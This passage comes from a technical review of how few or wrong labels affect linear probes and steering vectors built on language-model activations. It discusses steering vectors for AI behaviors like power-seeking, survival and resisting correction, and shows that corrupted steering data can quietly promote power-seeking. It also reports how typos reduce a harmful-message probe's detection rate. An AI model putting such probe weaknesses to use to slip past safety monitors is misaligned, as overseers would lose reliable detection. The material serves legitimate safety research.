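$$\eta \le \frac{1}{C}, \qquad |\mu|^2 \ge C\ln\frac{N}{\delta}, \qquad d \ge C\max\!\left(N|\mu|^2,\; N^2\ln\frac{N}{\delta}\right).$$

The last condition is hard to meet. Even if $C$ were only 1, a guarantee with 95% probability would need about 6,600 dimensions for 32 examples and 29,000 for 64. The seven-billion-parameter models discussed so far have 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. Chatterji and Long suspect that the condition is stricter than necessary, and their simulations support this. They used 100 examples, a 10% flip rate and at most 3,000 dimensions, far fewer than the theorem requires. When the number of informative features grew fast enough with the dimension, the test error still approached the best possible value.

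A probe can be accurate even if its direction is poor. Chatterji and Long illustrate this with 100 experts who vote on a yes-or-no question, each independently right 75% of the time. Flipping the votes of 25 experts leaves the majority more than 95% accurate, but it moves the vector of weights on the experts' votes 60° away from the best one.

We can estimate the same effect for our running example by treating the random parts of the examples as exactly perpendicular. With $R=32$, the angles to the true direction are approximately:

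| Labels and method | 16 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|
| All correct, either method | 55° | 29° |
| An eighth wrong, difference of means | 62° | 37° |
| An eighth wrong, logistic regression trained to the maximum margin | 67° | 65° |

With random errors, collecting more examples greatly improves the difference of means but hardly improves the fully trained logistic regression. To fit a wrong label, logistic regression has to outweigh the pattern in all the other examples, which gets stronger as the set grows. Each mislabeled request ends up with about 1.7 times the weight of a correct one at 16 examples per class, and 3.6 times at 100. Stopping training early, like the strong penalty from the previous section, keeps logistic regression closer to the difference of means.

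The theorem holds even if an adversary chooses which labels are wrong, but it doesn't cover the annotator who marks every "kill" question as harmful. It limits how widely the examples may scatter in any one direction, compared with the distance between the classes. In the earlier example, "kill" shifts the activations three times as far as harmfulness does, which exceeds that limit. A mislabeled "kill" question shares its largest component with every other "kill" question, so fitting its label changes the scores of them all.

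### Correcting the loss

If a researcher knows how often annotators make mistakes, the training objective can allow for it. The best-known method comes from Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. Let $\rho_+$ be the chance that a truly harmful request gets the label "harmless", and $\rho_-$ the chance of the opposite mistake. Let $\ell(t,y)$ be the loss when the probe outputs $t$ and the label is $y$. They replace it with

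$$\tilde\ell(t,y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y)-\rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-} .$$

If both error rates are 10%, the corrected loss is 1.125 times the loss for the given label minus 0.125 times the loss for the opposite label. If the true label is "harmful", the probe trains on "harmful" nine times in ten and on "harmless" one time in ten. On average, the loss terms for "harmless" cancel, leaving exactly the loss for the true label.

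The cancellation works only if the error rates are right. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes the need to know these rates as the bottleneck in applying most existing methods. Suppose a researcher audits 32 labels from a larger set and finds three wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 2% to 25%. At 2%, the two multipliers are 1.02 and −0.02, so the correction does almost nothing. At 25%, they are 1.5 and −0.5. The method also needs a separate rate for each class. If all three errors are among 16 truly harmful requests, the interval for that class runs from 4% to 46%. If the whole set has only 32 examples, the researcher already has the correct labels from the audit, so the formula is unnecessary.

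Natarajan and colleagues did not need to know the noise rates in their experiments because they tried several values and kept the one that worked best on held-out data. In a set of 32, that could mean judging each value on eight held-out examples, some of them probably mislabeled. Their theoretical guarantee is also weak at this size. The bound on the extra loss contains the term $2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2N}$, which for 95% confidence is 0.43 with 32 examples and 0.31 with 64. For a loss between 0 and 1, a very poor probe could still satisfy the bound.

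The correction has a further problem when a boundary can separate all the examples. For logistic regression with the same error rate $\rho$ in both classes, the formula simplifies to

$$\tilde\ell(t,y) = \log\!\left(1+e^{-yt}\right) - \frac{\rho}{1-2\rho}\,y\,t .$$

Once the probe has fitted every label, right or wrong, making $\mathbf{w}$ longer increases $yt$ for every example. The second term then falls without limit, so the corrected loss has no minimum, and training makes the probe more confident in the wrong labels too. A penalty on the length of $\mathbf{w}$ restores a minimum. If the classes are the same size, the second term then pulls $\mathbf{w}$ toward the difference of means. A researcher who expects random errors can use the difference of means directly, without estimating an error rate.

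Later methods estimate the errors while training the classifier. *Imprecise Label Learning* (Chen, Shah and colleagues, 2023) treats the true labels as unknown and trains on all the labelings that the given labels allow, weighted by their probability under the current model. This removes the need to know the error rate, but both the concept and the errors must still be learned from a few dozen examples.

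### Why pretrained models may resist errors

The theory so far treats the activations as given. In a language model, they come from pretraining on a large amount of text, so the model may already represent the concept clearly before anyone labels an example. The labels then only have to indicate which existing pattern the researcher means.

A clearly represented concept has a small $R$ in the cosine formula. With 16 examples per class and 20% of the labels wrong, the cosine with the true direction is 0.39 for $R=32$ and 0.86 for $R=2$. A probe memorizes wrong labels from the first step if it has fewer than 53 examples per class at $R=32$, or fewer than about three at $R=2$.

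Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far pretraining can make up for poor labels. They wanted to learn how humans might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they trained a large model on labels from a much smaller one and compared it with the same large model trained on correct labels. They measured how much of the performance gap between the small model and the correctly trained large model this closed. If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels 70%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, then training on the small model's labels closed half the gap.

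On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. It typically recovered about half the gap between the weaker model's accuracy and its own accuracy when trained on correct labels. On the task closest to safety training, predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, stronger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. When the stronger model was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on this task often rose at first and then began to fall before it had seen all the training data once.

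Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. A model trained on human writing may clearly represent what people tend to say, including their mistakes, which would make human errors easier to copy than a small model's.

In one of their experiments, they put only five labeled examples into the prompt and let the model infer the task from them, without changing its parameters. Across seven language tasks, the models did worse with the weak supervisor's labels than with correct ones, so errors in even five labels hurt performance despite pretraining.

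Theorists have since shown that a student's advantage can be large. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, studied regression on randomly generated features and found cases where the student's error falls at the best possible rate as data grows, while the teacher's error doesn't fall. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found that the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so a tenfold reduction in the teacher's error would reduce the student's about a hundredfold. They also found conditions where the student doesn't improve on the teacher.

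Other work describes the limits of learning from imperfect labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds that depend on how accurate the weak model is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that performance still falls short of training on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels can destabilize a student when the test data differ from the training data.

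### Which errors a student copies

Burns and colleagues used linear probes to compare random and systematic errors directly. They trained weak supervisors on a model's activations for science questions, using only the first few entries of each activation vector. The supervisors labeled 13,000 new examples, and a student probe that could use the whole vector was trained on these labels. The student could reproduce its supervisor's rule exactly, and it was barely more accurate than the supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right, so it had copied many of the mistakes.

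Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped correct labels until the error rate matched that of the supervisors' labels. This time, the student became much more accurate than the labels it trained on. The researchers attach the condition "with enough data", and 13,000 labels is about 200 times as many as 64. By the effective sample size from the previous section, 64 labels with a 20% flip rate are equivalent to about 23 correct ones.

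Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain the difference for students that train a linear readout on fixed activations. In the simplest case, they split the supervisor's error into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that the student can represent and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that it can't. Let $A$ be the mean squared error that the student would have with correct labels. Then

$$\text{supervisor's error} = \lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2+\lVert e_{\text{out}}\rVert^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A+\lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 .$$

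The student inherits the first part in full and filters out the second. Two equally accurate groups of supervisors can therefore produce very different students. In one example, both groups have an average squared error of 5, but the student's is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

Even unlimited unlabeled data can't always reveal which case applies. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are all identical, but the true answers differ. Learning from the first supervisor reduces the error by 3 in one situation and increases it by 1 in the other. A few correct labels can show which case applies. The number needed depends mainly on the number of available supervisors, not on the thousands of dimensions in the activations.

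This filtering assumes far more examples than a small safety set contains. By Cover's result, a linear probe can fit any pattern of errors in a training set of 64 examples with 4,096 dimensions, and it will fit every error unless a penalty or early stopping limits it. The probe fits random errors mostly along directions that no other request shares, but it fits the error on "kill" questions along a direction that many future requests will share.

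Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, tested shared errors of this kind on four image datasets. In one, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land, so a weak teacher can learn to judge by the background. The team trained only the final classification layer of each model. When the teacher had learned from skewed data, students gained less as their own training pictures became more balanced. In the safety example, adding harmless "kill" questions to balance the set could likewise backfire if the same annotator labels them, because the annotator would mislabel those too.

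Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that penalizes confident mistakes less, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher's data had been skewed, part of the benefit came from discarding many of the unusual pictures. A set of 32 has few examples that can be discarded, and this method might discard the harmless "kill" questions first.

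## What happens to probes and steering vectors when labels are few or wrong?

With hundreds of examples, probes and steering vectors usually tolerate a moderate share of random label errors. Steering vectors from 800 pairs, for example, work almost as well as those from error-free pairs until between 10% and 20% of the pairs are wrong. Too few labels can be a bigger problem, even if all of them are correct. With about 32 labels, one type of probe on a 72-billion-parameter model detects harmful requests fairly well but hardly beats guessing at telling true statements from false ones. Researchers have mostly varied set size and error rate separately, so there is little direct evidence about sets that are both small and mislabeled.

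### Fewer labels and flipped labels on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks. These ranged from easy ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline made the front page. They trained the probes on the activations of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text, and got similar results when they repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

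One study tested whether the features of a sparse autoencoder are a better input for a probe than raw activations. If one feature already represents the concept, the labels are needed only to identify that feature, which should help most when labels are scarce or unreliable. For each task, the researchers averaged each feature separately over the positive and negative examples, kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most, and fitted logistic regression to those.

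In one series of experiments, the training set grew from 2 to 1,024 examples in 20 steps. In another, the team randomly flipped from 0% to 50% of the training labels, in steps of five percentage points. The test labels stayed correct throughout.

For the small sets, they imitated a researcher choosing among methods. They trained five standard kinds of probe on the raw activations, picked the one that scored best on validation data, and measured its AUROC on the test set. Then they repeated the process with sparse autoencoder probes added to the candidates. The added probes did not meaningfully improve the average test AUROC at any set size.

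With very few examples, choosing a method by validation score became unreliable. Several methods often tied with perfect scores, and a tie-breaking rule then picked a sparse autoencoder probe. A perfect score means little at this size, because a probe that ranks examples at random will place two held-out positives above two held-out negatives one time in six.

Wrong labels cause a similar problem, because the validation data contain errors too. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore didn't use validation scores to choose between methods in the flipped-label experiments. They directly compared logistic regression on the raw activations with one sparse autoencoder probe, which used 128 of about 16,000 features. Logistic regression was better on average. The sparse autoencoder probe did better on many individual tasks, but it did worse as the flip rate rose.

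A short calculation shows how flipped validation labels blur a comparison. Suppose the classes are equally large and each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$. A probe whose true AUROC is $a$ then has an expected validation AUROC of

$$0.5 + (1-2\varepsilon)(a-0.5).$$

With 20% of the labels flipped, probes with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.85 would score 0.77 and 0.71 on average. With 16 validation examples per class, chance typically shifts an AUROC in this range by about 0.09, which is more than the 0.06 gap between the two probes.

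The effective sample size from earlier lets us compare the two series. For a difference of means, 1,024 labels should be about as useful as 369 correct ones if 20% are flipped, and about as useful as 41 correct ones if 40% are flipped.

### Why sparse autoencoder features didn't help

Even with plenty of correct labels, sparse autoencoder probes beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of the tasks. One reason is that a feature may cover only part of a concept. For the "living room" task, a single feature had an AUROC above 0.99 on English texts, but this fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, because the feature doesn't respond to the French phrase.

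Other concepts seem to be spread over many features. On almost every task, the probes improved as they used more features. Probes also worked better with autoencoders that use more active features to describe each activation vector. A probe that keeps only a few features discards some of the information that logistic regression can use in the raw activations.

Bricken and colleagues earlier reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoder probes on one dataset about biological weapons. Their probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, sparse autoencoder probes beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. The figure fell to 8.7% when they added a stronger baseline, a probe on raw activations that learns which tokens to weight most.

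Wrong labels may also make the choice of features worse, though the team didn't test this. Flipping 20% of the labels shrinks each feature's expected difference between the classes to 60% of its original size, while differences due to chance stay about the same size. If all 16,000 features varied independently and by the same amount, and none were related to the task, the 128 largest differences would still all exceed about 2.7 standard errors. A relevant feature with an expected difference of 4 standard errors would be selected if the labels were correct. With 20% flipped, its expected difference would fall to 2.4, and it would usually not be selected.

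### Where a probe stores the errors

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, studied which directions a probe uses to fit wrong labels. They fitted logistic regression to the activations of three frozen, pretrained image networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They flipped 20% or 40% of the training labels and tested the probes against correct labels.

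They then restricted the probe to the directions along which the activations vary most. With correct labels, the probe did best with all or nearly all directions. With flipped labels, it did much better with only 40 to 100 of them:

| Network and flip rate | All directions, default penalty | Best number of directions | All directions, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 20% | 73.6% | 79.0% | 80.6% |
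| ResNet-18, 40% | 64.0% | 76.7% | 78.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0, 20% | 68.3% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, 40% | 49.0% | 85.0% | 85.9% |

With correct labels, accuracy was 82.6% for ResNet-18 and 88.8% for EfficientNet-B0. The 40 most variable directions contained at least 98.5% of the separation between the class averages. The many remaining directions added little information about the classes but let the probe memorize labeling errors.

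A stronger penalty on the length of $\mathbf{w}$ worked even better than removing directions. However, Wang and Zhang tuned it using 1,000 correctly labeled validation pictures, which someone with only 32 doubtful labels would not have. Wang and Zhang's probes also had about four to ten training examples per dimension, whereas a small safety set has far more dimensions than examples.

### Corrupting the data behind a steering vector

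Anderson and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of wrong labels in steering. Their six behaviors were coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive, and resisting correction. They used three open chat models, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. For each behavior, they computed a steering vector from 800 pairs and tested it on 200 multiple-choice questions. They measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the answer that shows the behavior and the answer that doesn't.

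Swapping the labels of up to about 20% of the pairs had little effect on steering, but swapping more weakened it considerably. Most of the weakening came from the vector becoming shorter, because the team had set the steering strength $\alpha$ using the clean vector and did not adjust it. Replacing pairs with strings of random characters did less harm than swapping labels and had little effect on steering at rates of up to 40%.

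Label errors may do more damage to harder concepts than these results suggest, because Anderson and colleagues deliberately chose behaviors that steer well. With 800 pairs and $R=32$, the cosine formula predicts that a 40% flip rate would lower the cosine with the true direction to about 0.7. The direction hardly changed in their experiments, which suggests that their behaviors have a much smaller $R$.

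Examples of a different behavior do change the direction. The team replaced some of the pairs for one behavior with pairs for another, and tried this for every combination of the six. The outcome depended on how the two clean vectors relate. Coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction have a cosine of −0.67, so their vectors point in largely opposite directions. Coordinating with other AIs and seeking power have a cosine of 0.80. If the two vectors are equally long and chance plays no role, the geometry gives:

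| Corruption of the coordination data | Share of pairs | Remaining length along the intended direction | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | 20% | 60% | 0° |
| Swapped labels | 40% | 20% | 0° |
| Pairs about resisting correction | 20% | 67% | 13° |
| Pairs about resisting correction | 40% | 33% | 42° |
| Pairs about seeking power | 20% | 96% | 7° |
| Pairs about seeking power | 40% | 92% | 15° |

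Pairs from an opposed behavior generally weakened the intended effect and shifted the model toward the opposed behavior. Pairs from a similar behavior had smaller and less consistent effects on the intended behavior, and sometimes strengthened it. They still generally pushed the model toward the similar behavior. In a few cases, Mistral and OLMo did not pick up the added behavior.

A developer could easily miss this because, at moderate levels of corruption, the vector still produces the intended behavior and passes tests for it. Corruption also barely changed the steered models' scores on a 100-question version of a common general-knowledge test. A developer would have to test for power-seeking to notice that a vector for coordination also promotes it.

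### Replacing the average with a robust one

A few distant examples can shift an ordinary average a lot. Robust estimators limit this shift, and Anderson and colleagues tried several of them. A method by Lee and Valiant worked best. It starts with the ordinary average and treats the examples closest to it as the core. It gives the other examples less weight the farther away they are, then averages everything again. The team applied the method separately to the positive and negative examples and subtracted the results as usual.

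On mislabeled data, the robust version steered nearly as well as a clean vector, except when 40% of the pairs were wrong. It restored much of the vector's lost length but pointed in about the same direction as the ordinary difference of means. It also largely reversed the damage from opposed behaviors and did almost no harm on clean data.

The robust method was less dependable when the behaviors were similar. In one experiment, the team mixed power-seeking pairs into the wealth-seeking data. The robust vector ended up closer to power-seeking than the ordinary vector did, because the method had given less weight to genuine wealth-seeking examples. The activations for the two behaviors overlap, so an example's distance from the average was a poor indicator of whether it belonged in the data.

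Distance from the group's average is also a weak sign of a wrong label when a concept is noisy. Suppose 20% of the labels in each group are wrong and the activations scatter equally in all directions. If $R=2$, a mislabeled example lies about 26% farther from its group's average than a correct one. If $R=32$, it lies only about 2% farther, because the scatter in every example is much larger than the distance between the classes.

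The other estimators mostly gave the same vector as the ordinary average. *Median of means* splits the examples into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of these averages. This helps if a few extreme examples distort a few batches. But if 20% of the labels are wrong, almost every batch contains wrong labels, so the median shifts too. *Coordinate-wise pruning* drops extreme values in each coordinate. With $R=32$, a wrong label typically shifts each coordinate by only a quarter of its standard deviation, which is too little for pruning to detect.

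*Quantum entropy scoring* looks for directions in which the data have suspiciously high variance, and it often found no outliers at all. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to the data not being normally distributed, and probably also to there being more dimensions than examples. Real activations vary strongly along many directions, for instance with topic or length, so the extra variation from wrong labels may not stand out. The theory behind such methods also requires a number of examples proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$. With $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions and an error rate of $\varepsilon = 20\%$, that is about 100,000 multiplied by some constant.

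Robust averaging is riskier with a small set. If 13 of 16 harmful requests are about malware and 3 are about poisons, the poison requests may lie far from the average. Robust averaging could then give them less weight even though their labels are correct.

### How many labels a safety probe needs

Wu and Wei did not add label errors, but they measured more precisely than anyone else how probes improve with the number of labels. Across six datasets of their own, they found a formula for the probe's error, $E = 1-\text{AUROC}$. With unlimited labels, the error falls to a floor that depends on the model's size $N$, in billions of parameters:

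$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

With $D$ labels, the error is the floor plus part of the distance between the floor and 0.5, which is guessing:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5-E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt{N}}.$$

The constants $A$, $\alpha$ and $B$ depend on the task, model family and probe type. Because of the factor $\sqrt{N}$, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to get equally far toward its floor.

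Consider the dataset of true and false statements and the largest Qwen2.5 model, which has 72.7 billion parameters. The probe here reads every layer at every token. Wu and Wei fitted $A=0.147$, $\alpha=0.216$ and $B=3{,}427$, which puts the floor at 0.058. With 32 labels, $D\sqrt{N}$ is about 273, so the fraction is $3{,}427/3{,}700 = 0.926$. The predicted error is

$$0.058 + 0.442\times 0.926 \approx 0.467,$$

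or an AUROC of about 0.53. The formula is only approximate, with a typical miss of 0.03 for this family. A curve fitted to the 72B model alone gives an error of about 0.45, which is still close to guessing.

A simpler probe that reads one layer at the last token does much better with so few labels. Its AUROC on the same model and task was up to 0.28 higher. The all-layer probe has to fit 655,360 weights from 32 labels, compared with 8,192 for the simpler probe. Many of the all-layer probe's weights belong to early layers that carry little information about truth. On the three largest Qwen2.5 models, the all-layer probe did better only from about 10,000 labels.

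The task matters at least as much as the probe. The next table gives the number of labels that the all-layer probe needed to reach an AUROC of 0.80 or 0.90:

| Task | 0.80, 7B model | 0.80, 72B model | 0.90, 7B model | 0.90, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request or harmless twin | 96 | 32 or fewer | 920 | 120 |
| The same, hidden in data an agent reads | 250 | 34 | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Assistant agrees with a false claim | 870 | 280 | 3,000 | 780 |
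| True or false statement | 6,200 | 480 | not reached | 2,900 |
| Harmful request inside a jailbreak | 5,000 | 540 | not reached | 20,000 |
| Content breaks a given policy clause | 2,600 | 1,100 | 220,000 | 88,000 |

"Not reached" means that a million labels were not enough. Label quality may explain some of the differences. The policy labels combine human votes, lists of categories and judgments by language models, and Wu and Wei suspect that they contain more errors than the others. In the harmful-request dataset, an automated check flagged about 5% of the pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear, but the team kept them.

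### Why public datasets look easier

32 labels can look sufficient on public safety datasets because the wording reveals the label. Wu and Wei examined 14 such datasets with the all-layer probe on the 7B model and found a median AUROC of 0.90 at 32 labels. The formula predicts 0.51 for the same probe and model on their own true-or-false dataset.

A classifier trained only on which words occur in a text, without a language model, had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on each of the 14 public datasets.

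Wu and Wei paired the texts in their own datasets to prevent this. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one is about which printer makes passable stage money. Even so, some words still indicated which request was harmful. Pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. Editing reduced this surplus to 7,377.

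Strong word cues could also make a dataset look resistant to wrong labels. A cue that clearly separates the two groups has a small $R$, so random errors hardly change its direction. If a researcher flips 20% of the labels in such a dataset and the probe still works, the result may hold only for the word cue.

### Small sets with wrong labels

No published study seems to have varied set size and error rate together for probes or steering vectors built from a few dozen examples. The closest is a check by Anderson and colleagues, who repeated some of their 800-pair experiments with 8,068 pairs. The results varied less from run to run but were otherwise similar. The cosine formula predicts this. With $R=32$ and 20% wrong labels, it gives a cosine with the true direction of 0.95 for 800 pairs and 0.99 for 8,068, but only 0.39 for 16.

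Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, provide a rough comparison from training. They fine-tuned a small language model to answer questions with fixed options, such as which department should handle a message. With correct labels, its accuracy rose from 74.3% with 143 examples to 86.9% with 2,818. They added errors only to the full set:

| Wrong labels among 2,818 | Change in accuracy |
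|---|---|
| 10%, at random | −0.2 points |
| 20%, at random | −3.4 points |
| 40%, at random | −8.7 points |
| 20%, always the option most easily confused with the right one | −7.4 points |

On the curve for correct labels, a loss of 3.4 points corresponds to about 1,130 examples. So 20% random errors did about as much harm as discarding 60% of the data, compared with the 64% that the effective sample size predicts for two classes. The errors between easily confused options did as much harm as discarding about 80%. These figures are rough because each error setting had only one run and the smaller sets also received fewer training steps.

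If the same conversion holds for probes, random errors in 20% of the labels would multiply the number of labels needed by about 2.8. A probe on the 72B model would then need about 8,000 labels instead of 2,900 to reach an AUROC of 0.90 on true and false statements. Nobody has tested this, and errors that share a feature could do more damage than random ones.

An experiment on small sets would need many repetitions because the number of wrong labels varies between sets. If each of 16 labels has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 19% of sets contain no errors and 21% contain three or more. Anderson and colleagues averaged three runs per setting, which is reasonable for 800 pairs but far too few for 16. More runs would add little computing time, however, because fitting a probe to a few dozen stored activations is fast. Kantamneni and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers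 could flip labels at each of their 20 set sizes.

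## What if the labels are ambiguous and not wrong?

Labels can mislead even when none of them is wrong. People often disagree about whether a text is harmful, so a label partly depends on who gave it. Correct labels can also correlate with an unrelated feature, such as final punctuation, and a probe may learn that feature instead of the concept. Researchers also disagree on what counts as an example of deception. If two of ten "deceptive" examples are really role-play, a probe may score harmless fiction above real deception.

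### How often annotators disagree

*BeaverTails* (2023) is a public collection of chatbot answers that crowdworkers labeled as safe or unsafe. Its larger version averages 3.34 annotations per question-answer pair. The workers agreed on 81.68% of the safety labels. When they compared answers by harmlessness, agreement fell to 60.91%.

An agreement rate of 82% can come from random mistakes or from ambiguous answers. Suppose the rate is the chance that two workers give an answer the same label. If each worker mislabels a random 10% of the answers, the rate is 82%, and a majority vote among three workers cuts the errors to about 3%. The rate is also 82% if workers always agree on 63% of the answers and flip a coin for the other 37%. Voting doesn't help with those, since the majority of three coin flips is as random as a single flip. In a set of 32 examples, random mistakes would leave about one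 wrong label after the vote. If workers flip coins on ambiguous answers instead, about 12 examples are borderline, and a new vote would change about six labels.

Disagreement seems to cluster on borderline cases. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. A language model had written the prompts at 11 intended levels of harm, from 0 to 1. Ratings varied most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt in that range asked which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

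Language models also disagree when they act as annotators. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five models label the *BeaverTails* answers about drugs and weapons. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers.

The number of labels counted as wrong can depend on who judges them. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the labels on 1,000 sentences from a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. The majority verdict of three language models contradicted 25% of the labels. In an earlier check with native speakers, the figure was 13%.

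### Why they disagree

To find out why people disagree, Oesterling and colleagues fitted a few readable rules to each annotator's labels and compared those rules with ones fitted to expert labels. The annotators had judged a chatbot's reply in each of 350 conversations where users tried to provoke an unsafe one. The conversations come from *DICES Dataset* (2023), by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues.

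Some annotators marked a conversation as unsafe because the user was offensive, even when the chatbot responded well. They had misunderstood the task, and clearer instructions could fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered these replies safe, but the written policy was unclear about them.

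Annotators also differ in their values. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennials mostly called this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age causes the difference.

Datasets can also differ in what their labels describe. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that *BeaverTails* can label a harmful request as safe if the answer refuses it, whereas many moderation datasets label the request itself. A researcher who combines the two kinds of dataset could end up with very similar refusals in both the harmful and the harmless group.

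### What a majority vote discards

Aroyo and colleagues collected labels from 104 people for every conversation, after removing 19 others for careless work. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse on 4%. If the crowd was wrong where it disagreed with the experts, its errors were systematic. A probe trained on the expert labels would learn a broader concept of harm than one trained on the crowd's.

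Most annotation projects use three to five people per item. Suppose 40% of the population considers a request harmful. Three randomly chosen annotators will produce a "harmful" majority 35% of the time, and the final label won't show that opinion was divided.

Many researchers therefore want to keep the disagreement. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how people judge AI-generated images, cites work that treats differing labels as a sign of different perspectives, and examines such disagreements to find gaps in existing annotation rules. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered unsafe some conversations that the overall majority called safe. A model trained on majority labels would not learn that these groups disagreed. Li and colleagues predicted people's ratings significantly better when they adapted safety models to individual raters.

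But not all disagreement is principled. In *PluriHarms*, the raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the traits could interact. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues note that traits could never explain much, because most of the variation is between prompts. Some of the unexplained variation is probably due to carelessness, and Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences from mistakes.

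With a small set, keeping the disagreement is easy. Let $p_i$ be the share of annotators who call request $i$ harmful. The difference of means can use these shares as weights:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,\mathbf{x}_i}{\sum_i p_i} - \frac{\sum_i (1-p_i)\,\mathbf{x}_i}{\sum_i (1-p_i)} .$$

A request counts fully toward one label if the annotators all agree, and equally toward both if they split evenly. An evenly split request cancels out if the two labels have the same total number of votes. Collecting ten opinions on each of 32 requests takes only 320 judgments. But this weighting also counts votes from people who misread the task, so a developer with a fixed policy may prefer to correct those labels first.

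### When punctuation predicts the label

A probe trained on unanimous, correct labels can still learn the wrong concept. One of the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues studied was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's. A single sparse autoencoder feature achieved an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to periods and other punctuation. The probes read the last token, which was more often a period in the ChatGPT texts and more often a space in the human texts. Logistic regression on the raw activations also responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

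We can calculate the effect on a difference of means. Let $\Delta$ be the part of the difference that comes from authorship and $\mathbf{u}$ the shift that comes from a final period. If shares $q_{\text{AI}}$ and $q_{\text{human}}$ of the texts end in a period, the expected vector is

$$\Delta + (q_{\text{AI}} - q_{\text{human}})\,\mathbf{u} .$$

Suppose the shares are 90% and 50%, and $\mathbf{u}$ is perpendicular to $\Delta$ and three times as long. Even though every label is correct, the vector then turns by 50°, as it would with systematic mislabeling.

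In small sets, such links also arise by chance. Suppose half of all texts end in a period, regardless of who wrote them. The share that do will typically differ by about 18 percentage points between two random groups of 16, which is enough to turn the vector by 28°. With groups of 1,000, the difference is typically about 2 points, which turns the vector by 4°. Pairs of texts that differ only in the concept would avoid this problem and also remove the word cues that make many public datasets solvable with 32 labels.

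### Typos shift the score

Small surface changes to text also affect probes after they are trained. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied how ordinary typing errors affect three open models. Hitting a neighboring key rotated the activations at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average. Less than 15% of that rotation remained about ten tokens later.

They then tested a linear probe that detects malicious messages from the last token of the user's turn in Llama 3.1 8B. They added about three errors to each message, such as a period in place of a question mark or a typo in the last word. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.993. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless messages, the probe caught 85.4% of malicious messages, down from 97.4%, so it missed more than five times as many. A language model used as a judge rated about 95% of the edits as preserving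 the user's intent, so the correct label had rarely changed.

The training corpus had 168,440 messages, so a shortage of labels wasn't the cause. Someone with 32 labels is probably worse off. If the harmful examples come from hurried users and the harmless ones from a polished template, typos will predict the label.

David and colleagues appended a short fixed text to each message and took the activations there, further from the typos, which reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.6. Training on messages with typos still left a loss of 3.7 points. Averaging over the last 16 tokens also worked well for errors near the end, but lost 4.5 points when every second word had a typo.

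### Any prominent feature can pass for truth

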